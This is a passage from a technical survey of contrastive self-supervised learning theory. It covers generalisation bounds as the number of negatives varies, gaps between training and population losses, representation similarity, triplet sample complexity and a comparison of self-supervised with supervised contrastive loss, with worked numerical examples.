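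Longer training can improve performance on one downstream task while harming it on another. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning*, followed sixteen methods that learn from images without labels. As training continued, classification of whole images kept improving, but segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, got worse. They measured segmentation by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which compares the overlap between predicted and true regions with their combined area. On COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes, MoCo v3 had an mIoU of 30.9% at an earlier checkpoint but only 15.1% at the end of training.

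Dai and colleagues traced the drop in MoCo v3 to dimensional collapse in the vectors for small parts of an image. This is more recent evidence that the problem Jing and colleagues described can do harm in practice, although it does not test the mechanisms they proposed. Many of the sixteen methods are not contrastive, but DenseCL is, and it lost only 1.4 points on the same test, so the severity varies widely even among contrastive methods.

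The decline may have causes other than overfitting, since DINO, a non-contrastive method, still lost 4.0 points when Dai and colleagues trained and evaluated it on the same dataset. Training loss was a poor guide to when to stop training for segmentation. Choosing checkpoints by training loss lowered the average mIoU by 1.0 point, while choosing them by labelled segmentation performance raised it by 3.6 points. Using a label-free measure of class separation and effective dimension raised it by 3.0 points.

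Other studies find that the effect depends on the training method. In *Multi-Label Contrastive Learning* (2024), which trains on images with several labels each, results improved with longer training under most contrastive losses, but under a baseline contrastive loss they peaked early and then declined. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) reports a larger difference between non-contrastive methods. A network trained to predict features from several layers of a second network improved for 600 epochs. When it predicted features from only one late layer, its classification accuracy peaked at about 100 epochs and had fallen by more than nine points at 1,200.

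The agreement that Luthra and colleagues measured also weakened when they trained well beyond 1,000 epochs, so the bias that keeps two runs similar early on may not last. In Calder and Lee's analysis, the network can lose structure in a similar way, by eventually spreading its clusters out. If this happened in ordinary training, whole-image classification should eventually get worse, but Dai and colleagues saw it improve throughout. Either the decline takes longer than a usual training run, or other properties of deep networks prevent it.

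## How well the training loss predicts the population loss

The SimCLR network that Rabin and colleagues trained learned to match copies of its training images but not of other images. Generalisation bounds limit this kind of gap between the training loss Lₙ and the population loss L. They also limit the estimation error, which is at most twice the largest gap between the two losses over the function class. The earliest bounds for contrastive learning grow with the number of negatives k, while some recent ones shrink as k grows. Better proofs explain part of this change, but the bounds shrink only because theorists now compare the training loss with a different population loss.

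### Uniform convergence and Rademacher complexity

If we choose a function before seeing the data, its training loss is an average of n independent terms, and its distance from the population loss shrinks like 1/√n. For a loss between 0 and 1 and n = 10,000, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, implies that the two losses differ by less than 0.014 with 95% probability.

Training uses the data to choose the function, so it favours functions whose training loss is low by luck. Theorists therefore bound the difference between training loss and population loss for every function in the class at once, an approach called uniform convergence. For a class of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions, the same inequality gives a bound of 0.19 instead of 0.014.

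Neural networks form infinite classes, so counting functions does not work. Rademacher complexity instead measures how well a class can match random noise. Toss a fair coin for each training term, write εᵢ = 1 for heads and −1 for tails, and look for the function whose losses agree best with the coins:

R = E max over f of (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ g_f(zᵢ).

Here zᵢ is the i-th training term, an anchor with its positive and negatives, and g_f(zᵢ) is its loss under f. A class with a single function has R = 0, because the coins cancel out on average. A class that can give each term a loss of 0 or 1 at will has R = ½. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

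L(f) ≤ Lₙ(f) + 2R + 3b√(log(2/δ)/(2n)),

where b is the range of the loss. For the class that can fit anything, 2R is 1, so the bound carries no information.

### Training terms with k + 2 inputs

Each term of a contrastive training loss contains k + 2 inputs, all of which pass through the same encoder, whereas a term in ordinary supervised learning contains only one. A proof therefore has to account for how much complexity the loss adds when it combines k + 2 outputs.

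The theorem also requires independent terms, so each anchor needs its own positive and negatives. For 1.2 million anchors with 16,382 negatives each, this would take about 20 billion images. In a SimCLR batch, however, each copy is the anchor in one term, the positive in another and a negative in all the rest. Arora and colleagues assume fresh negatives in their theorem but mention in a footnote that they reuse negatives in practice.

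### From k to log k

The proof by Arora and colleagues depends on how much the loss can change when the encoder's outputs change. Moving the anchor's vector changes all k gaps between positive and negative similarity. If each of 10,000 gaps changes by 0.1, the Euclidean distance between the old and new lists of gaps is √10,000 × 0.1 = 10. Measuring the change by Euclidean distance therefore introduces a factor of √k. The encoder's complexity introduces another, because the proof uses a separate random sign for every coordinate of all k + 2 vectors. The resulting bound on the difference between the training and population losses is of order k√(d/n).

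Lei, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generalization Analysis for Contrastive Representation Learning* that, for an earlier image system with 65,536 negatives, the bound needs at least 65,536²·d anchors to be informative, where d is the number of dimensions. With 128 dimensions, that is about 550 billion anchors.

They removed almost all of the dependence on k. The absolute values of the logistic loss's derivatives with respect to the gaps add up to less than 1 (at τ = 1), so the loss cannot change by more than the largest change in any one gap. In the example, this limits the change in the loss to 0.1 instead of 10. The hinge loss has the same property because it depends only on the smallest gap.

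To use this property, the proof has to approximate every gap separately. It splits each training term into k triplets, each with the anchor, the positive and one negative, which gives nk triplets in total. The complexity of a class on nk examples is typically √k times smaller than on n examples, and this cancels the √k left elsewhere in the proof. The bound is then of order √(d/n) times logarithms of n and k. With 1.2 million anchors, increasing the number of negatives from one to 65,536 typically increases the bound's main term by a factor of only 1.5.

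The constants are still large. Lei and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the complexity measure in their bound, for any class that contains −f whenever it contains f. Even at this limit, the main term is about 87 for unit vectors, τ = 1, 1.2 million anchors and 65,536 negatives, although the loss cannot exceed 13.1. Reducing the term below 1 would require about 100 billion anchors.

Another of their bounds shrinks like d/n instead of √(d/n) when the training loss is close to zero. In the latent-class model, collisions often keep the loss from getting that low. With ten classes and 512 negatives, collisions alone keep the population loss above 3.9. The faster rate is more plausible when positives are copies of one photograph, because collisions are then rare.

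### Deep networks

For deep networks, the bound of Lei and colleagues contains the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. A matrix's Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and it can be much larger than the factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. *Generalization Analysis for Deep Contrastive Representation Learning* (Nong, Ledent and colleagues, 2024) instead uses spectral norms, which measure the largest such factor. A layer of 64 units that only rotates its input has a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of 8. Over ten such layers, the product of the spectral norms is 1, while the product of the Frobenius norms is about a billion.

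Nong and colleagues' proof uses covering numbers. A covering number is the fewest networks needed so that every network in the class has outputs on the data close to those of at least one of them. The proof gathers the inputs from all training terms into one dataset and covers the encoder on it. If the cover approximates every vector well, it also approximates every gap well, and therefore the loss. The number of negatives affects only the size of this dataset, which appears inside a logarithm.

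The bound also depends on how far each layer's weights are from fixed reference values, such as their values before training. In the ten-layer example, with zero as the reference and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is about 2,000/√n, compared with 27 billion/√n for the earlier one.

Depth has a stronger effect here than in ordinary classification. Each gap involves multiplying two network outputs, so the product of spectral norms appears squared. With ten layers that can each double a vector's length, the factor is about a million instead of about a thousand. Nong and colleagues replace one of the two products with a chosen length R, but must add the fraction of training terms that contain an output longer than R. Another version applies similar checks to intermediate layers.

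Another theorem gives a bound that grows with the size of the network instead of its norms. The theorem defines size as the number of units, but the paper's discussion describes it as the number of parameters. The difference matters because ten layers of 64 units have 640 units but about 41,000 weights.

They compared the bounds on networks with two to ten layers, trained on MNIST with ten negatives per anchor. Their bounds were smaller than the earlier ones, especially for deep and wide networks. However, they dropped constants and logarithms from all the bounds, so the comparison does not show whether any bound is smaller than the loss.

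### Reused inputs

These proofs all assume fresh inputs for every term, and Nong and colleagues name reused inputs as an open problem. Two of them, Nong Minh Hieu and Antoine Ledent, worked on this problem in 2025. Whiteley (2026) explains in *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss* that they relaxed the independence assumption using U-statistics, which are averages over the sets of inputs that can be formed from a fixed pool.

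For example, a hundred labelled photographs, ten from each of ten classes, form 81,000 triplets with a negative from another class. These triplets contain far less information than 81,000 independent ones, because at most 33 of them can be chosen without reusing a photograph. Standard proofs for U-statistics divide such sets into groups whose members do not overlap, and the resulting bound is about as large as the bound from one group alone. If this argument is applied directly to contrastive learning, the bound again loosens as the number of negatives grows, because fewer large sets fit in the data without overlapping. A pool of 1.2 million photographs contains only 73 non-overlapping sets of 16,384, the number of inputs in one SimCLR term.

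### Comparing with all possible negatives

The bounds so far compare the training loss with a population loss that has the same k. Adding negatives changes both losses, and nothing in these bounds rewards a larger k, so the best a proof can do is remove k altogether. Li and colleagues instead compare the training loss with L∞, the loss with all possible negatives. Their training loss is

Lₙ = (1/n) Σᵢ τ log((1/k) Σⱼ exp((s(xᵢ, yᵢⱼ′) − s(xᵢ, yᵢ))/τ)),

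where yᵢ is the positive for the anchor xᵢ and yᵢⱼ′ is its j-th negative. Like the decoupled loss, it leaves the positive out of the inner sum. They then split the difference into two parts:

L∞ − Lₙ = (L∞ − E Lₙ) + (E Lₙ − Lₙ).

E Lₙ is the average of the training loss over random samples. The inner error, L∞ − E Lₙ, arises because each anchor meets k negatives instead of all of them. The outer error, E Lₙ − Lₙ, arises because there are only n anchors. Earlier papers used E Lₙ as their target, which made the inner error zero by definition. With L∞ as the target, the inner error is positive and shrinks as k grows. Extra negatives therefore help under the new target, whereas under the old one they hurt or at best made no difference.

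The inner error comes from the logarithm. In the earlier example, exp(s/τ) is 1 for half of all negatives and 9 for the rest. The full loss contains the logarithm of the average of these values, log 5 = 1.61. With one sampled negative, the logarithm is either log 1 or log 9, and these average 1.10, which is 0.51 too low. The shortfall is 0.26 with two negatives, 0.11 with four and 0.003 with a hundred, so it shrinks roughly like 1/k.

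A uniform convergence argument would usually give only 1/√k. To prove the faster rate, Li and colleagues rewrite the logarithm as a minimisation problem:

τ log E′ exp(Δ/τ) = min over μ of (μ + τ E′ exp((Δ − μ)/τ)) − τ,

where Δ is the negative's score minus the positive's. Estimating the left-hand side from k negatives is then the same as fitting one number, μ, to k examples. Because the function being minimised is strongly curved, replacing one negative moves the best μ by an amount of only order 1/k. Results on algorithmic stability, which concern how much a fitted value depends on any single example, turn this into a bound of order 1/k on the inner error. Together with the outer error, the total is of order 1/k + 1/√n. If the constants were equal, negatives beyond about √n would add little. With 14 million anchors, √n is about 3,700.

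Changing the target does not change the trained network, and a large inner error does not always matter. Suppose there are three equally likely classes with one negative, τ = 1 and the positive left out of the inner sum. The equilateral triangle has a loss of −1 with one negative and −0.73 with all of them, so its inner error is 0.27, but it minimises both losses. A bound that shrinks as k grows can explain better representations only if the two losses are minimised by different representations.

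### Shared negatives

The rate of 1/k requires a separate set of negatives for each anchor, which Li and colleagues assume in their supervised setting. In their self-supervised setting, all anchors share one set, and the bound is of order 1/√k + 1/√n.

When each anchor has its own set of negatives, some anchors get too many hard negatives and others too few. These deviations average out over the anchors, leaving only the shortfall. If the anchors share one set, the same deviation can affect all of them. In the example with two kinds of negatives, a shared set of a hundred typically shifts the logarithm by 0.08, which is 25 times the shortfall.

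Training also fits the network to the shared set, so the network can overfit to those negatives. The inner error bound therefore grows with the number of weights when negatives are shared, but does not depend on it when they are separate.

Both results assume that the negatives are independent of the positive pairs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in practice one anchor's negative may be another anchor's positive.

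### The size of the constants

For scores between −B and B, Li and colleagues bound the inner error with separate negatives by 2τ exp(8B/τ)/k. Unit vectors have B = 1. Whiteley proved a tighter bound for unit vectors, which becomes τ(exp(2/τ) − 1)²/(8k) after multiplying by τ to match the loss of Li and colleagues. The inner error can never exceed 2, because cosines range only from −1 to 1. A bound is therefore informative only if it is below 2:

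| τ | Bound of Li and colleagues | Informative from | Bound of Whiteley | Informative from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,960/k | k ≈ 3,000 | 5.1/k | k = 3 |
| 0.5 | 8.9 million/k | k ≈ 4.4 million | 180/k | k ≈ 90 |
| 0.1 | 10³⁴/k | k ≈ 5 × 10³³ | 3 × 10¹⁵/k | k ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |

At τ = 0.1, neither bound is informative for any number of negatives that a computer could process.

The actual inner error can be tiny. For vectors spread evenly over 128 dimensions, with τ = 0.1 and 16,382 negatives, the error is about 4 × 10⁻⁶, while the bound of Li and colleagues is about 7 × 10²⁹. But better proofs cannot remove the exponential dependence on 1/τ in general, because Whiteley constructs a case where it is unavoidable for large k.

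Rare negatives that closely resemble the anchor can make the inner error large. Suppose one negative in a million points in the same direction as the anchor and all the others point the opposite way. At τ = 0.1, the rare negative contributes e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as much to the sum as any other, so such negatives dominate the full loss. More than 98% of random sets of 16,382 negatives, the number in SimCLR's largest batch, contain none of them, and the inner error is then about 0.6.

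Other papers also differ on the rate. Li and colleagues note that Oko and colleagues had already obtained 1/k with a Taylor expansion. Wang and Isola had found a slower rate, which Li and colleagues cite as k^(−2/3) and Whiteley as k^(−1/2). The stability argument also covers a broader family of losses, although for most of them it gives only k^(−1/2).

The bounds on the outer error are also too large to be informative. If the unspecified constant factor is 1, the bound of Li and colleagues is about 20 for a fully connected network with 50 layers, 25 million weights and spectral norms of 1, trained on 1.2 million anchors. The loss can vary by only 4. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 80 billion anchors.

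Whiteley bounds the outer error for encoders whose outputs change smoothly with their parameters. In this bound, k appears only in an average over the sizes of the negative inputs, which stabilises as k grows. The bound of Lei and colleagues instead uses the size of the largest input, which can keep growing with k if the inputs have no maximum size. Pixel values have a maximum, so the improvement matters less for images.

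Whiteley's bound also shrinks when the weights stay close to their starting values, which is consistent with early stopping reducing overfitting. At τ = 0.1, with 25 million parameters and 1.2 million anchors, the bound exceeds 12,000 unless the weights barely move, while the loss, which Whiteley does not multiply by τ, can vary by only 40.

The theorems are meant to explain what the gap between the training and population losses depends on, but their bounds are too loose to show that the actual gap changes with k or n at the rates they give.

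### A search among k items

Whiteley avoids the exponential constant by choosing yet another target. Suppose that we look for an item related to a query among k new items, and pick each item with a probability proportional to exp(similarity/τ). An ideal search would weight the items by the density ratio p⁺/p⁻ instead. The cross-entropy between the two searches measures how poorly the learned one imitates the ideal one. For the decoupled loss, the k-negative population loss minus log k differs from the average cross-entropy by at most

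(4/(τk)) · E (p⁺/p⁻)²,

where E averages over random pairs of a query and an item.

With C equally likely classes that do not overlap, the density ratio is C with probability 1/C and zero otherwise, so its average square is C. For ten classes, τ = 0.1 and 16,382 negatives, the bound is 0.024, which is informative because the difference could otherwise be as large as 20. If the positive stays in the denominator, as in SimCLR, the bound increases by log(1 + e^(2/τ)/k), which is 10.3 in this example.

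The result is much weaker when every photograph is its own class. With 1.2 million photographs, the bound for the decoupled loss is about 2,900. A random set of 16,382 items would also rarely contain another copy of the query's photograph, so even the ideal search would usually find no match.

### Varying the negatives in CLIP training

Li and colleagues tested the effect of k by training CLIP models on 6, 10 or 14 million image-caption pairs. In each run, they picked a random 1%, 10%, 40%, 70% or 100% of the pairs to supply the negatives. The captions of these pairs served as negatives for all images, and their images for all captions. They used FastCLIP to contrast each anchor with the whole set while processing small batches. Every run processed 320 million samples. They measured ImageNet accuracy without training a classifier, and how often the top result was correct when matching images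 and captions from MSCOCO and Flickr.

Performance improved as the number of negatives, k, increased, then levelled off at a value of k between √n and n, but closer to n. This roughly fits the bound for shared negatives, whose two terms balance when k is about n. With separate negatives, the terms would balance at about √n. Li and colleagues conclude that performance depends on k more favourably than the 1/√k in their theorem suggests.

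The evidence for this scaling is limited. Even the smallest set, with 60,000 negatives, was far larger than √n, which ranges from about 2,400 to 3,700. The continued gains show that the benefit does not stop at √n, but it could stop at a fixed multiple of √n. Between 6 and 14 million anchors, the levelling-off point should grow by a factor of 2.3 if it follows n and 1.5 if it follows √n. These two possibilities are hard to distinguish because neighbouring values of k in the experiment differ by factors of 1.4 to 10.

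The amount of repetition also varied with n, from about 53 passes through the smallest dataset to 23 through the largest. Li and colleagues report accuracy and retrieval instead of the losses, so the experiment shows that more negatives help but not that the inner error shrinks.

In this experiment, k is the number of different negatives used in the whole run, not in one batch. Ordinary CLIP training draws its negatives from the entire dataset, so it already has k = n. The results are therefore evidence against contrasting every anchor with a small fixed set of negatives, but they do not show that larger batches would help.

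## Whether the minimiser on a finite sample resembles the ideal one

If the training and population losses are close, a network's loss will be about the same on new data, but its representation may still differ from the ideal one, in that their tables of cosines disagree. Even two representations whose cosines nearly agree can differ in accuracy on a downstream task. On a finite sample, an unrestricted function can minimise the training loss and still bear no resemblance to the ideal minimiser, so any resemblance in practice has to come from the network.

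### Close losses with different representations

In the three-class example, if dogs and cats are at opposite poles and lorries are at right angles to both, the pairwise cosines are −1, 0 and 0, instead of −½ for every pair. With one negative, this arrangement raises the loss by 0.033 at τ = 1 but by only 0.00002 at τ = 0.1, because at the lower temperature a similarity gap of 1 is enough to bring the loss on a draw close to zero. At τ = 0.1, the two representations therefore have almost the same loss but are clearly different, although a linear classifier separates the classes perfectly in both.

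Saunshi and colleagues showed with their shuffling argument that accuracy can differ even when the losses are exactly equal. It can also differ when the representations are close. If all dogs are at one point on a circle and all cats are one degree away, a linear classifier can tell them apart perfectly. Moving each point half a degree can merge them, and accuracy drops to 50%.

We can rewrite the excess loss to see what it controls. Let L* be the lowest value of the all-negatives loss over all scores. A score s(x, y) implies a distribution of positives for each anchor,

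p_s(y|x) ∝ p⁻(y|x) exp(s(x, y)/τ),

and (L(s) − L*)/τ equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution p⁺ and p_s, averaged over anchors. The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are equal, and it gives little weight to outcomes that are improbable under the true one. A low excess loss therefore means that the implied distribution is nearly correct. The remaining question is whether nearly equal distributions require similar vectors.

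Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that models with nearly the same distribution need not have similar representations. They studied models in which the probability of a label y for an input x is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), a family that includes the contrastive predictive coding of van den Oord and colleagues. Earlier work had shown that if two such models have exactly the same distribution, and their vectors span the whole space, then an invertible linear map turns one model's vectors into the other's.

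The counterexample starts with label vectors of equal length spread around a circle, with each input's vector close to that of its correct label. The second model has the same clusters in a different order, and each label vector moves with its cluster. For a suitable order, no linear map relates the two models' input vectors. As the label vectors get longer, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature, both models give almost all the probability to the correct label. They then disagree only about labels that both consider very unlikely. In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, the results were:

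| Length of label vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

A canonical correlation of 1 would mean that the representations match up to a linear map.

They also found a condition that does guarantee similarity, based on a distance between the models' log-probabilities. If two models give a label probabilities of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁸, the difference adds very little to the KL divergence, but the logarithms differ by 6.9. The distance standardises each model's log-probabilities and measures how much the remaining disagreement varies across inputs and labels. If it is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2dε on a scale from 0 to 1, where d is the number of dimensions. In the counterexample, the distance stayed near 1.32 while the KL divergence vanished. In 128 dimensions,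 the guarantee is informative only if ε is below 1/256. Contrastive training also does not minimise this distance.

The same kind of disagreement appeared in trained networks. Nielsen and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional outputs. The truck cluster lay between cars and ships in one run and between cars and horses in another. The two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. The KL divergence between the models was about 1.1, so their distributions were not close. The experiment therefore shows that models with similar losses can have different representations, which is a weaker result than the theorem. Such rearrangements are also unusually easy in two dimensions.

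On synthetic data, as layer width increased from 16 to 256 units, networks learned distributions that were closer to each other under the new distance, and their representations became more similar. Wider networks may therefore tend to learn similar representations even when the loss does not require it.

### What a low loss guarantees

A low excess loss does guarantee good retrieval, by the inequality of Li and colleagues. If A(s) is the probability that a random positive outscores a random negative for the same anchor (ties count as half), and A* is its best possible value, then

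A* − A(s) ≤ √(2(L(s) − L*)/τ).

To derive this inequality, suppose first that there is a single anchor, and let K be the KL divergence between p⁺ and p_s. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that p⁺ and p_s assign to any event differ by at most √(K/2). If positives came from p_s, ranking candidates by s would be optimal, because the ratio p_s/p⁻ increases with s. Replacing p_s with p⁺ changes A by at most √(K/2) for each of the learned score and the best score, so the shortfall is at most 2√(K/2) = √(2K). Averaging over anchors gives the result.

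If a sequence of training runs brings the population loss down to L*, retrieval becomes as good as possible. Statisticians call this property consistency. But minimising the loss on one finite sample does not ensure that the population loss reaches L*.

The guarantee can be very loose when vectors have unit length, because L* is the minimum over unrestricted scores. With ten classes, the simplex arrangement ranks candidates perfectly, so its true shortfall is zero. The inequality allows a shortfall of 1.66 at τ = 1, which is no restriction, and 0.016 at τ = 0.1.

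The result is consistent with the existence of low-loss representations that fail at classification, because A(s) depends on what counts as a positive. If the positives are altered copies of the anchor's photograph, a shuffled representation can rank them perfectly, since it gives all copies of a photograph the same vector. A(s) does not depend on whether the next most similar photograph shows a dog or a cat.

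If the positives come from the anchor's class, the same inequality does concern class labels. With ten classes that do not overlap, A* is 0.95, because a tenth of the negatives share the anchor's class and positives can be ranked above them no better than chance. Getting close to 0.95 requires ranking most members of the anchor's class above members of other classes.

### Positive pairs as links

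To see what an unrestricted function does on a finite sample, we can draw each training input as a point and each positive pair as a link. Take eight photographs, four of dogs and four of cats, and suppose that training uses only four positive pairs:

```
  dog A --- dog B        cat E --- cat F

  dog C --- dog D        cat G --- cat H
```

Dogs A and B are not linked to dogs C and D, so in the training loss dog C appears only as a negative for dog A, just as cat E does. Awasthi and colleagues' argument applies with the four linked pairs in place of classes. The minimiser maps each pair to a different vertex of a regular tetrahedron, so the two pairs of dogs have cosine −⅓, the same as a pair of dogs and a pair of cats.

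In the population loss, a dog's positive can be any of the four dogs. With one negative and τ = 1, the losses are:

| Arrangement | Training loss | Population loss |
|---|---|---|
| All dogs at one pole, all cats at the other | 0.410 | 0.410 |
| Each linked pair at a corner of a tetrahedron | 0.349 | 0.630 |
| All photographs at one point | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The minimiser of the training loss has an estimation error of 0.220. It achieves less than a quarter of the possible reduction in population loss, even though the training set included every photograph and lacked only some of the pairs.

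A linear classifier trained on labels for all eight photographs can still separate dogs from cats, since a plane can divide the corners of a tetrahedron in any way. With labels for only dog A and cat E, the mean classifier also classifies their partners, B and F, correctly, but is at chance on the other four. Its expected accuracy is 75%, compared with 100% for the ideal representation. Missing links therefore increase the number of labels the downstream task needs.

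Photographs outside the sample are a bigger problem. The training loss has no term for them, so an unrestricted minimiser can put them anywhere. If the sample is a tiny part of the population and the minimiser maps all other photographs to one point, its training loss is as low as possible, but its population loss is about log(k + 1), the same as for a representation that maps every input to one point.

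### How many pairs connect a class

The groups in a class gradually merge as more pairs are drawn at random from it. A class of N images becomes a single group at about (N ln N)/2 pairs, a standard result on random graphs. The last image to join is usually one that no earlier pair included. After m random pairs, the expected number of images not in any pair is about N·exp(−2m/N), which falls to one when m reaches (N ln N)/2.

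CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so the threshold is (5,000 × ln 5,000)/2, or about 21,300 pairs. A 95% chance of connecting the whole class requires about 28,800 pairs. Both are small fractions of the 12.5 million possible pairs in the class. With only 5,000 random pairs, about 80% of the images belong to one large group, and about 680 are in no pair at all.

Connecting a class does not guarantee that its images end up at one point. Links pull images together, but images of the same class also serve as negatives for each other. Suppose that each of C classes is at its own corner of the simplex, there are very many negatives, and at least one dimension is unused. Moving the images of one class slightly apart in that dimension lowers the training loss if the average squared distance between linked images is less than t times the average between random images of the class, where

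t = (1 − e^(−a))/(1 + (C − 1)e^(−a)) and a = C/((C − 1)τ).

With ten classes, t is 0.17 at τ = 1, 0.45 at τ = 0.5 and 0.9998 at τ = 0.1. With 21,300 random pairs, an image has 8.5 links on average, and we can always move the images so that linked images separate only about 0.3 times as much as random ones. Because 0.3 is less than 0.45, the minimiser at τ = 0.5 spreads the class out even if links connect all of it. Preventing this kind of spread takes at least about 33,000 pairs at τ = 0.5 and almost all of the 12.5 million pairs at τ = 0.1.

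In the population loss of the latent-class model, any two images of a class can form a pair, so linked images separate as much as random ones. The ratio is then 1, which is always above t, so each class stays at one point. The ideal and finite-sample minimisers therefore differ most at low temperatures, which most current systems use.

SimCLR pairs each image only with altered copies of itself. If copies of two photographs never coincide, no link joins the photographs, however long training lasts. Collecting more photographs only adds separate groups. Slight overlap between copies of different photographs makes little difference to an unrestricted function. The source-identification test of Saunshi and colleagues implies a ratio of at most about 0.01 within a CIFAR-10 class, far below the 0.17 needed even at τ = 1.

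If SimCLR nevertheless places photographs of two different dogs close together, the loss alone cannot explain it. The network must be transferring what it learns from one photograph to another through its shared weights.

### Learning to compare items from triplets

Restricting the function makes it possible to infer some relations from others. In *Optimal Sample Complexity of Contrastive Learning*, Alon, Avdiukhin and colleagues (2023) asked how many triplets are necessary to learn a distance function on N items. Each triplet shows that an item x is closer to y than to z. The learner has to predict the answer for new triplets from the same distribution with a small error rate. The theory allows any distribution of triplets and any placement of the items in d dimensions.

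The number of triplets required is the smaller of Nd and N², up to constants and the dependence on the error rate. For N = 5,000 photographs in d = 128 dimensions, Nd is 640,000. An arbitrary distance function with no dimension limit would require N², or 25 million. Both numbers are far below the 62 billion comparisons that 5,000 photographs allow.

The lower bound comes from a set of independent comparisons. In the example, 128 reference photographs are at right angles to each other. Each of the other 4,872 photographs can then be either closer to the first reference photograph than to the second or further from it, and the same is true for every other reference photograph. This gives 127 × 4,872, or about 619,000, comparisons, and each possible combination of answers can be produced by some placement of the photographs. Knowing half of the answers therefore does not help predict the rest.

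To prove the upper bound, Alon and colleagues write each comparison as the sign of a quadratic polynomial in the Nd coordinates. Together, n such polynomials can produce only a limited number of sign patterns. Once n is a large enough multiple of Nd, this number is smaller than 2ⁿ, so some combinations of answers are impossible and the learner can begin to generalise.

If the learner knows that distance depends only on class membership, about N triplets are enough for N items. The proof also draws same-class pairs as links. Any N links between N items contain a closed loop, and the other links in that loop already imply that the two items joined by the last link share a class. An unrestricted minimiser of the contrastive loss is not bound by this implication, because it can treat two items without a direct link as negatives and separate them.

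Engineers often require positives to be closer than negatives by a margin. Arvanitakis and colleagues proved that if every negative is at least 1 + α times as far from the anchor as the positive, with α below 1, the number of triplets for N items is of order N/α² in any dimension. This removed a factor of log N from Alon and colleagues' earlier upper bound. For 5,000 items and α = 0.2, N/α² is 125,000.

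The proof projects all the vectors onto a random line. With a margin of α = 0.2, the positive remains closer than the negative with probability at least 55.8%, in any number of dimensions. But if the answers to the triplets are random and there are enough triplets, no placement on a line can satisfy noticeably more than half of them. So no set with many more than N/α² triplets allows every combination of answers.

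Both papers tested their predictions on trained models. Alon and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 100 to 10,000 triplets from CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. They compared the difference between training and test error with √(N/(320n)), where N is the number of images, n is the number of triplets, and 320 is a constant based on a textbook. For 50,000 images, the formula gives 0.125 with 10,000 triplets. With 100 triplets it gives 1.25, which cannot be right because guessing gives an error of 0.5. Except for such small samples, the predictions were within a constant factor of the measurements.

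In another test, they varied the number of images from 100 to 10,000 and took the correct answers from the distances in a pretrained network. The measured and predicted errors agreed within a factor of two. With k negatives per anchor, the curves for different k nearly coincided once the prediction included the factor of log(k + 1) from their upper bound on the number of samples.

Arvanitakis and colleagues compared dimensions of 16, 64 and 256 at α = 0.2, and the error curves nearly coincided, as the theorem predicts. In the CIFAR-100 test, however, the model was a linear map applied to features from a pretrained network, so those features may explain part of its good generalisation.

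These results concern new comparisons between items that the learner may already have seen. The theory treats each photograph as a label without content, so it cannot explain how a network handles a photograph outside the N items. Even a correct prediction of the error rate does not determine the vectors, because many placements satisfy the same comparisons.

### Comparison with a supervised loss

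Another approach is to compare the self-supervised loss with a loss that uses labels and has a known minimiser. Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, use the decoupled loss and a version that excludes negatives from the anchor's own class. For C classes of equal size and τ = 1, they proved that every function satisfies

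0 ≤ L_self − L_sup ≤ log(1 + e²/(C − 1)).

Same-class negatives are at most 1/(C − 1) times as numerous as the others. Because cosines range from −1 to 1, each of them can contribute at most e² times as much to the sum inside the logarithm as a negative from another class. At other temperatures, the factor becomes e^(2/τ), which changes the bound greatly:

| Classes | Bound at τ = 1 | Bound at τ = 0.1 |
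|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 17.8 |
| 100 | 0.072 | 15.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.0074 | 13.1 |

If d is at least C − 1, the supervised loss is lowest when each class is at a single point and these points form a simplex. The bound does not show that self-supervised training approaches this arrangement when there are many classes, because it holds for any division of the images into equally large classes, including a random one. The self-supervised loss is therefore just as close to a supervised loss computed with random labels.

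The self-supervised loss differs little between these possibilities, as a calculation for 100 classes at τ = 1 shows. The simplex arrangement for the true classes has a loss about 0.007 above the lowest value possible with unlimited dimensions. The simplex arrangement for 100 random classes has the same loss if copies of different images never coincide. Luthra and colleagues acknowledge that two losses can be close without their minimisers being close or having similar representations.

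Their experiments measured what networks learn in practice. They trained ResNet-50 networks with both losses and then fitted linear classifiers using 100 labelled images per class. The test accuracies were:

| Dataset | Self-supervised loss | Same-class negatives excluded |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.7% | 73.7% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 72.9% | 81.3% |

The gap between the two losses shrank as the number of classes grew and stayed within the bound, though it increased slightly during training. The difference in accuracy, however, was larger on CIFAR-100 (12.0 points) than on CIFAR-10 (9.3 points), even though the bound on the loss gap is about eight times smaller for 100 classes than for ten.

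They compared the trained geometry with the simplex by dividing the variance within each class by the squared distance between class means. The ideal value of this ratio, V, is zero. Self-supervised training lowered V only moderately, but it lowered Ṽ, a directional version that counts only the variance along the line between two class means, by about a factor of ten. Each class therefore remained widely spread instead of collapsing to a point, but became thin in the directions that separate it from other classes.

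Variance at right angles to the line between two means does not move an image towards the other class, which explains how a classifier can succeed despite a large V. Luthra and colleagues proved that with m labelled images per class, where m is at least ten, the classification error is at most

(C − 1)(14Ṽ + 28.5V/m).

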